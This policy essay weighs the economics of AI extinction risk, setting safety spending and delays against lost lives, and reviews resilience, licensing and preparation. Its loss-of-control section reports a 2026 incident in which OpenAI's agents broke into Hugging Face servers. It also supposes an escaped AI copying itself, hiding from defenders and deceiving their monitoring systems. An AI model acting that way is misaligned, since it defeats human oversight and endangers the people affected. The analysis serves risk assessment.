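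Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far stricter conclusion. In their baseline, AI raises growth to 30 per cent a year, γ is 1.5, and the government discounts the future by 3 per cent a year. Under these assumptions, the government should accept a one-off risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28 per cent, and even the superforecasters' median is above that limit. The limit rises to 45 per cent if γ is 1 and falls to about 0.001 per cent if γ is 2.

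Much of the limit's strictness comes from how they value life. They set wellbeing to zero at bare subsistence, and their published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With γ at 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones values it at 6. Using Jones's value in their baseline raises the limit from 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent. The 0.28 per cent limit is therefore weak evidence that a risk of 0.38 per cent is too high to accept.

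### How much to spend on safety

In a later paper, Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI whatever happens, and asks what society should pay to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, derives the formula

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here s is the share of national income (GDP) to spend, and δ is the risk of extinction. V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption, and is about 180 for an American. η measures how effective the spending is, so if society spends 1 per cent more, the risk falls by η per cent. With a risk of 1 per cent and a cautious η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8 per cent of GDP.

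In the full model, η depends on how much society already spends. The baseline assumes that the danger comes at the end of ten years and that half of it can't be removed at any level of spending. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. For a risk of 1 per cent, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, roughly five times what the United States spends on its armed forces. That would reduce the risk to 0.67 per cent. If the risk starts at 0.5 per cent, the best policy is to spend 8.3 per cent of GDP, and if it starts at 0.1 per cent, the best policy is to spend nothing. In the baseline, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 0.24 per cent.

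Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen ones, including risks between 0 and 2 per cent. The optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third, usually because the risk was very low or the money achieved little.

These sums are large because the model uses a high value of life, which is standard in American policy. The effectiveness of the spending is much less certain. Jones assumes it, because there are no data on how much a billion dollars of research reduces the chance of extinction. It is also doubtful that anyone could usefully spend 15.8 per cent of GDP on AI safety. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, notes that all American investment in AI was then about 1 per cent of GDP. The model supports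 the claim that current spending is too low more strongly than it supports any particular amount.

### What a delay achieves

Delaying AI can make it safer only if somebody uses the time to reduce the risk. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension* (Houlden, 2024) adds a six-month pause to Jones's framework. In the model, AI raises growth to 30 per cent a year with a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent, and the pause reduces that risk to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. In most of the cases Houlden tries, the pause does more harm than good because everyone waits longer to become rich. It helps only if extra consumption stays valuable as people get richer and the government either discounts the future very little or gets the larger reduction in risk.

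The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks lost growth is only a small part of the harm a delay would do. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since 170,000 people already die every day. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, average remaining life expectancy might rise from 40 years to 1,400. Launching it immediately would then increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent, because (1 − 0.97) × 1,400 is about 40.

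That calculation again compares launching AI now with never launching it. Bostrom's later models include the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. When the risk starts low, the best choice in these models is usually to launch as soon as possible, or to wait a couple of months if safety research is extremely fast. The models assume everyone has a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, which gives a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. With a 1 per cent risk from AI, a year's delay is therefore never worthwhile, even if it makes AI perfectly safe, because more than 2 per cent of people die during that year.

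But only about 0.7 per cent of the world's population dies each year, since most people are young or middle-aged. The constant rate therefore overstates the harm of a short delay by a factor of more than three. With the real death rate, a year's delay would be worthwhile at a 1 per cent risk if it removed about three-quarters of that risk, even if AI would otherwise immediately end all deaths.

Bostrom recommends developing AI quickly and then pausing briefly before releasing it, because researchers can learn most from the finished system. He considers only people now alive, and he points out that someone who is old or seriously ill has more reason to hurry than a healthy 20-year-old. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, treats Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he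 reaches 65.

The main unknown in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) is how much safety can improve in a year. Gan separates the danger of operating a model, which accumulates every month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one. If a company develops the same models more slowly and learns nothing in the meantime, the danger from operating them increases and the danger from moving to stronger ones stays the same. A delay without safety research could therefore make a catastrophe more likely.

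Gan's own scenario has a high probability of catastrophe, 75 per cent if AI is developed at full speed. Doing safety research first reduces this to 8 per cent, but customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received from AI over five years. In the same scenario, a company that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the danger every 2.9 months.

At that pace, a year of research would remove about 94 per cent of the risk, rather than the tenth assumed in the illustration. It would save about 77 million lives if the risk started at 1 per cent and 29 million if it started at 0.38 per cent, far more than the 6 million lost to the delay. At 0.01 per cent it would save only about 770,000, so the delay would still lose more lives than it saved. But the pace is a guess based on the AI Futures Project's judgements. The company would also have to stop serving its customers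 for the year, which would add to the cost.

### Pascal's wager

The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if God probably does not exist, because the possible reward is infinite. In the AI as Normal Technology essay on probabilities, Narayanan and Kapoor object that some reasoning about extinction has the same structure. In this reasoning, the loss includes the lives of everyone who might otherwise have been born, so it is so large that even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs every other concern.

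Suppose the future could hold a million billion people. A law that cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 100 million would then save 10 million lives in expectation, enough to justify the year's delay in the illustration. But nobody could detect so small a change, so an opponent could claim just as plausibly that the delay raises the chance of extinction by 1 in 100 million, and the same arithmetic would then count against the law.

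The illustration avoids this problem because it counts only people now alive. It places the danger within ten years because most victims of a catastrophe in 2090 would be people who are not yet alive. The largest possible loss is 8.2 billion lives, so an ordinary cost always outweighs the expected benefit if the probability is low enough, as it did at 0.01 per cent. Jones's figure of 15.8 per cent of GDP likewise gives no weight to future generations. Including one as large as the present population raises it to 29.5 per cent.

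In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley recommend that governments stay with this narrower method. Longtermism is the view that effects on people in the distant future should weigh very heavily in today's decisions. Shulman and Thornley argue that a democratic government cannot base its catastrophe policy on longtermism, because that would demand extreme sacrifices from people now alive. They also think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

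Counting future generations would not always favour a delay, because AI might protect them from other dangers. Ord's estimates for nuclear war and engineered pandemics add up to about 0.03 per cent a year. If AI would end both dangers, each year without it would leave a 0.03 per cent chance that future generations never exist. A law that delayed AI by a year and reduced its risk from 0.01 to 0.009 per cent would still fail the cost-benefit test, because the delay would add more risk than the law removed.

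A 1 per cent risk is too large to count as Pascalian. People reasonably insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that in any given year. Someone who distrusts all such estimates, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, can still use the break-even point. To support the delay in the illustration, they have to believe that it would reduce the chance of extinction by at least 0.07 percentage points, which means believing that the chance is at least 0.07 per cent.

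### Spending on safety and restricting development

Safety research costs money, while a restriction on development also costs whatever AI would have done in the meantime. A low estimate can therefore justify the research and not the restriction. This table combines the illustration with Jones's baseline, using his formula for the risks he does not report:

| Chance of extinction within ten years | Lives saved by removing a tenth of it | Worth a year's delay that costs 6 million lives? | Yearly safety spending in Jones's baseline |
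|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 82,000 | No | None |
| 0.38% | 3.1 million | No | About 5% of GDP |
| 1% | 8.2 million | Yes | 15.8% of GDP |
| 3% | 25 million | Yes | About 27% of GDP |

On these assumptions, risks between about 0.24 and 0.73 per cent justify heavy spending but not the delay. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent falls in that range only if most of the danger comes within the next ten years. If the risk is spread evenly to 2100, it comes to about 0.05 per cent for the decade, which is too low to justify either policy.

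Even at a probability of 0.01 per cent, some research would probably be worth its cost. The optimal amount is zero in Jones's baseline because it assumes that spending an entire year's GDP would remove only a quarter of the total risk. If a research programme could instead remove a tenth of a 0.01 per cent risk, it would save about 3,400 American lives in expectation, worth $34 billion at $10 million each, so the United States alone could justify spending several billion dollars on it. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020.

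Research may not be able to replace restrictions, however. Gowers advises an institute that Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman set up in September to get mathematicians working on AI safety. Their work need not delay AI, but Tsimerman thinks an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more for safety, especially in the short term.

Many policies also combine the two. Lashkari observes that most proposals for reducing the risk affect how companies develop AI. If a government pays for better tests, for example, the tests will do little good unless companies wait for the results and act on them.

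The length of the wait then matters a great deal. Amodei's proposed waiting period, for example, is only about 60 to 90 days. If a year's delay results in 6 million deaths, a 60-day delay results in about 1 million, and must cut the risk by about 0.012 percentage points to break even. That means removing roughly 1 per cent of a 1 per cent risk, or 3 per cent of a 0.38 per cent risk. Even eliminating a 0.01 per cent risk would not justify this wait. If companies had to wait 60 days before each of six successive models, the delays would add up to about a year and would have to cut the risk by about 0.07 percentage points in total.

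## Can resilience and sector regulators deal with the catastrophes in question?

A precaution that delays nothing can be worth taking even if the chance of catastrophe is only 0.01 per cent. Whether such precautions are enough depends on the kind of catastrophe. People who fear AI mostly describe a cyberattack, a pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) distinguish between building resilience to such threats ("armor the sheep") and restricting AI ("defang the wolves"). Restrictions may also remove abilities that honest people need.

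### Cyberattack

In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. Technicians restored it within hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. Much of resilience against cyberattack consists of fallbacks like this, which help whether the attacker is a lone hacker, an army or an AI. For example, a hospital keeps copies of its records on a disconnected drive, and a water company makes sure somebody can run the pumps without a computer.

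AI makes skilled cyberattacks easier, so more people can attempt them. In June 2026, the intelligence agencies of five English-speaking countries warned that the danger was months away, not years, NTD reported in *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, gave a similar warning about hospitals and water treatment plants, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

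Each organisation is mostly responsible for its own defences, and sector regulators vary in what they can demand. The companies that run America's main power grid must meet cybersecurity standards. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to make states check the cybersecurity of water systems, but it withdrew the rule after several states and water associations sued.

A cyberattack alone would probably not be an AI catastrophe. To kill a large share of humanity, it would have to cut off power and food in many countries for months, or start a nuclear war. Present defences are weakest against an attack on thousands of systems that share one flaw, because there would be too few technicians to visit every substation.

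### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was better than nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not release the model to the public, but gave access to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

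Fixing the flaws proved much harder than finding them. An update under the same title, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported in May that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month. Companies with large security teams coped fairly well, and Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser. Much of the internet also runs on open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 of these projects itself:

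| Stage reached by 22 May | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported it | 6,202 |
| People had checked the report | 1,752 |
| They agreed that the flaw was real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had told the maintainers | about 530 |
| The maintainers had fixed it | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws that Anthropic passed on unchecked because maintainers asked it to. Anthropic pointed out that maintainers had not had long to respond and that some may have fixed flaws without announcing it. But it also admitted that the volunteer maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked it to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost nothing had been fixed and that outsiders had to take Anthropic's data on trust. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixes and calculated that only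 9.8 per cent of the findings had reached a maintainer.

The restriction gave defenders a short head start. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the project, and *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months. It also stated that, as far as Anthropic knew, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Within days Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards it now considered strong. By September OpenAI's Astra had reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI calls "critical", and OpenAI also planned to limit the model's strongest abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

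This episode partly supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view, because defenders who had the model found and fixed flaws that people had missed for decades. But they had time only because Anthropic kept the model from everyone else. Anthropic also decided alone whom to protect first. It expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will need the best defensive tools, and by June it had admitted about 200. It offered its partners up to $100 million of model use but gave only $4 million to open-source security groups. Governments could make better use of the next head start by paying people to repair open-source software.

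### Weaknesses in cryptography

Most encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, such as finding the factors of a very large number. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government but were withholding their methods, and they did not name the algorithms. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common families of public-key encryption. In *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Tsai (2026) quotes both Prince and British officials who saw "no immediate threat".

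A software company can correct a programming mistake, but if the mathematics behind an algorithm is weak, everyone who uses the algorithm has to replace it. Replacements already existed. American officials had spent years choosing new "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics, because they feared that quantum computers would one day break the old ones. The cryptographer Matthew Green had remarked in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world was already changing them (quoted in Willison, 2026).

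This is the best example so far of a robust policy in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, because preparing for one danger helped against another. But the new algorithms may also have weaknesses. In July, researchers using Mythos Preview seriously weakened HAWK, a candidate for post-quantum digital signatures. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that they published their method because nobody yet relied on HAWK. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, therefore treats the ability to switch algorithms quickly as a better measure of readiness than trust in any one algorithm.

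Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what the weaknesses are, expect to need until the first half of 2027 to switch all their systems. They had originally planned to take several years. Switching also does nothing for messages that somebody has already intercepted, and the US National Security Agency warns that adversaries are storing encrypted data to read later. A rule devised by the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows when this matters. If x is the number of years for which data must stay secret, y is the time needed to switch, and z is the time until an attacker can break the old encryption, then some data will be exposed if

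x + y > z.

Suppose a clinic needs two years to switch and must keep its patients' records secret for 30 years. If attackers learn the method in ten years, they will be able to read records the clinic sent this year, even though it switched eight years earlier.

Secrecy protects people only until someone else finds the methods. Two companies made their discoveries independently within months of each other, which suggests that a third could do the same, and everyone now knows from the announcement that there is something to find. The companies are also keeping the exact dates of their discoveries secret, so outsiders have little basis for estimating how much time is left. That is a reason to switch quickly, as eight technology companies urged everyone to do in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

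### Pandemic

In 2017 Canadian scientists revealed that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by post. DNA companies and health officials could intervene at several points if someone tried to make a dangerous virus this way. The company can check the order against a list of known pathogens. If the virus gets out anyway, officials can detect it early by testing sewage, slow it with masks and better ventilation, and vaccinate people.

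These defences work with or without AI, and information about biological weapons is already online. In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore consider bioterrorism no more an AI risk than an internet risk. They also note that governments have long spent too little on preventing pandemics. They would welcome more spending prompted by fear of AI, but would not want the money to go to measures aimed only at AI.

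This argument overlooks how many people might try. Suppose existing defences stop 99 per cent of attempts. With one attempt, the chance of a successful attack is 1 per cent. If AI gives enough people the necessary skill that there are 50 attempts, the chance is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 per cent,

although each defence works as well as before. AI may also help attackers get past the defences themselves. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software missed many of them. The makers of the software then improved it, and it caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. That was a success for resilience, though 3 per cent is a worrying remainder if many people are trying.

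Early detection is valuable because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every five days, they multiply about a million times in 100 days. Some governments and vaccine makers aim to produce a new vaccine within 100 days. The first COVID vaccine was approved almost 11 months after the virus's genome was published. Starting the 100 days two weeks sooner would mean about one-seventh as many infections when the vaccine was ready.

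Responsibility is divided here too. National health agencies watch for outbreaks and the World Health Organization coordinates their work, but the United States left the organization in January 2026. Many companies that sell DNA screen their orders voluntarily. At the end of 2025 no federal law required every American seller to do so, so a customer refused by one company could try another. Present defences would do worst against a virus that spread for months before anyone felt ill, because it could reach most of the world before doctors knew what to look for.

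### Loss of control

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same defences to work against a misaligned AI. To take over, an AI would have to break into computers, get money or persuade people to help it, and security measures already make each of these difficult for human criminals. Companies can also give an AI agent only the access it needs for its task, which limits the damage if it misbehaves.

The July break-in at Hugging Face tested these ideas. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents worked together to find flaws and ran code on dozens of servers. Ordinary security failed at both companies. OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

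The investigation was weak as well. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, wrote a 91-page report without pay, using $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. They did not see all the relevant files. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, complained that nobody outside OpenAI knows how far the agents got into the company's own systems. After an air crash, American investigators can demand the flight recorder and the airline's maintenance records. No American agency has that power over AI companies, and no sector regulator is responsible for an AI that escapes during a test.

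Better security and compulsory investigations would have helped with this incident and would probably help with many others. They offer much less protection against an AI that is more capable than the people defending against it. A human gang has a limited number of members, who need sleep and can be arrested, whereas an escaped AI could run thousands of copies of itself in several countries and keep quiet while it learned how the defenders worked. Cloud companies could look for unexplained use of their computers and cut it off, but they would first have to recognise the AI's activity. Ordinary rules are less adequate for this danger than for the other two.

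### Survivors who can recover

Resilience depends partly on learning from disasters. Aircraft became safer because investigators studied crashes and regulators changed the rules in response. This works only if people survive and can still change the rules. If AI killed a third of humanity, the survivors could rebuild and take precautions, but extinction would leave nobody to do so. A permanent loss of control might leave billions of people alive, but by definition they could not regain control.

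A defender of resilience can answer that its measures also make extinction less likely, by stopping the harm earlier. A virus cannot kill everyone if the DNA company refuses the order, or if officials contain the first outbreak. Suppose an attack has to get past four defences, each with a 50 per cent chance of stopping it. If the defences work independently, the attack succeeds only about 6 per cent of the time, and each further, equally effective defence halves that figure.

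This is a good answer for viruses and human attackers. Its weakness is the assumption of independence, as it is for an aircraft's backup systems. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an AI has an ability that defeats all the defences at once, such as deceiving the AI systems that every defender relies on. The attack then succeeds about 16 per cent of the time, because

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0625 ≈ 0.16.

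No number of extra defences of the same kind would bring that below 10 per cent. It is therefore important that some protection against loss of control works before a dangerous system exists, or at least before anyone runs it.

### Licensing as normal regulation

Nuclear power and aviation are ordinary technologies too, and nobody may run a reactor or fly passengers in a new type of airliner without a regulator's approval. Treating AI like other technologies could therefore mean that companies need a licence before they release a powerful model. Narayanan and Kapoor consider nuclear power the right comparison for AI accidents, because a careless country mostly harms itself and there was never an arms race to build power stations, but nuclear power is also among the most strictly licensed industries in the world.

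Opponents of licensing reply that governments built existing licensing systems around known failures and well-defined products. In 1938, for example, a year after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, the US Congress first required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. A regulator licensing a reactor also has a specific plant to examine, while developers keep updating an AI model and their customers use it for thousands of purposes.

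Nuclear history fits the reply less well. Congress required licences for private reactors in 1954, three years before the first full-scale American nuclear power station opened. A research reactor in Canada had partly melted in 1952, so engineers had some experience of accidents, but none at commercial plants. Regulators learned much of what they now know about reactor failures after licensing began.

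American universities need licences even for research reactors, because a reactor can be dangerous while people are only experimenting with it. An AI model can also be dangerous at that stage, as Hugging Face discovered when it was broken into, and a licence that applied only when a model went on sale would not have prevented the break-in. These cases count against an answer Narayanan and Kapoor could give, that a nuclear licence covers a use of physics rather than physics itself and that regulators should likewise supervise the use of AI.

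Deciding which models need a licence is harder. The California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a leading model, and the final training run for its base version apparently cost less than $6 million. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) use this example to argue that an agency should set such thresholds, since it can revise them much faster than a legislature. But they oppose licences that would require companies to prove in advance that their systems are safe, because governments have been bad at predicting how technologies will develop.

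The American government has blocked models without a licensing law. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it said other companies' models could find the same minor flaws without any such workaround. The government lifted the order after Anthropic made security commitments, and access began to return on 1 July, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

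Anthropic had an interest in making the order look unreasonable, but it accepts in its statement that a government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process. A licensing law could provide that process, with published standards, written reasons and a right of appeal. By Kapoor and Narayanan's own test, the June order was a more extraordinary measure than such a law, because it bypassed the normal process of government.

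### Preparing to act later

Winter and Bullock propose that governments avoid strict rules for now but spend heavily on building the capacity to impose them. They argue that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that waits for clear evidence of danger will start too late. They also want companies to report regularly to the government on their most advanced models. An earlier American proposal would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months.

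They also want to protect employees who warn the government about serious dangers even when nobody has broken the law. California's 2025 law gives special protection only to staff whose job is to deal with catastrophic risks. An engineer who noticed that a colleague's model was about to be released with Mythos-level hacking abilities might not qualify, and the release would probably be legal. Other proposals include more money for government testing and a reserve of outside experts for officials to call on in an emergency.

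In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, Egan, Michaels and Withers also propose plans for specific scenarios. Officials would rehearse with companies how to respond to an AI incident, review every serious incident, and prepare a compulsory testing scheme in case voluntary testing breaks down.

Winter and Bullock would spend "almost unlimited" money on preparation, even if there were a 95 per cent chance of wasting it. That is too much if the only benefit is to reduce an already tiny risk of extinction. Suppose preparation has a 5 per cent chance of removing a tenth of the risk. If the risk is 0.01 per cent, preparation would save 170 American lives in expectation, worth $1.7 billion at the usual $10 million per life. If the risk is 1 per cent, the benefit would be worth $170 billion. Either sum would pay for a good deal of expertise.

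Preparation is also of little use if officials lack the legal power to act on what they learn. Winter and Bullock decline to recommend much wider emergency powers because governments could abuse them, and they cite the Pentagon's attempt to punish Anthropic over the terms of a contract. They instead suggest rules that take effect only when a stated condition is met. For example, Congress could decide now that if independent reviewers begin to accept research papers written entirely by AI agents, companies must wait 60 days before using a stronger model in their own research. A sceptic who thinks this will never happen loses little by agreeing to the rule. It would work only if companies had to let outsiders test the models they use internally, since otherwise the condition could be met without the government knowing.

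### Which measures are defensible at which probability

The table below applies the earlier cost-benefit illustration to five measures. Each percentage is the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. As before, a year's delay loses 6 million lives and a 60-day delay loses about 1 million. The case for incident reporting and whistleblower protection doesn't depend on an estimate of that chance, because they cause almost no delay and also help with ordinary accidents.

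| Measure | 0.01 per cent | 1 per cent | 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Yes. It is cheap and lets others fix the same fault. | Yes. It should include incidents during internal tests. | Yes, but it is far from enough, because a report may come too late. |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes. It stops nobody from developing AI. | Yes. It should cover dangers that break no law. | Yes, for the same reason. |
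| Outside testing | Yes, if it causes almost no delay. Hacking and biological risks justify it even without a risk of extinction. | Yes, and it should be compulsory. A 60-day wait is worthwhile if it removes about 1 per cent of the risk. | Yes, with power to stop a model that fails. |
| Licensing | Not because of extinction, if it takes 60 days. Removing the whole risk would save fewer lives than the delay would lose. | Yes, if regulators have tests good enough to remove about 1 per cent of the risk for each 60 days of delay. | Yes. Removing about 0.1 per cent of the risk would justify a 60-day delay. |
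| A one-year halt | No. It would lose about seven times as many lives as it could save. | Only if it removes at least 7 per cent of the risk, which is doubtful if other countries continue. | Yes, if it removes at least 0.7 per cent of the risk. It could still fail if more careless developers took the lead. |
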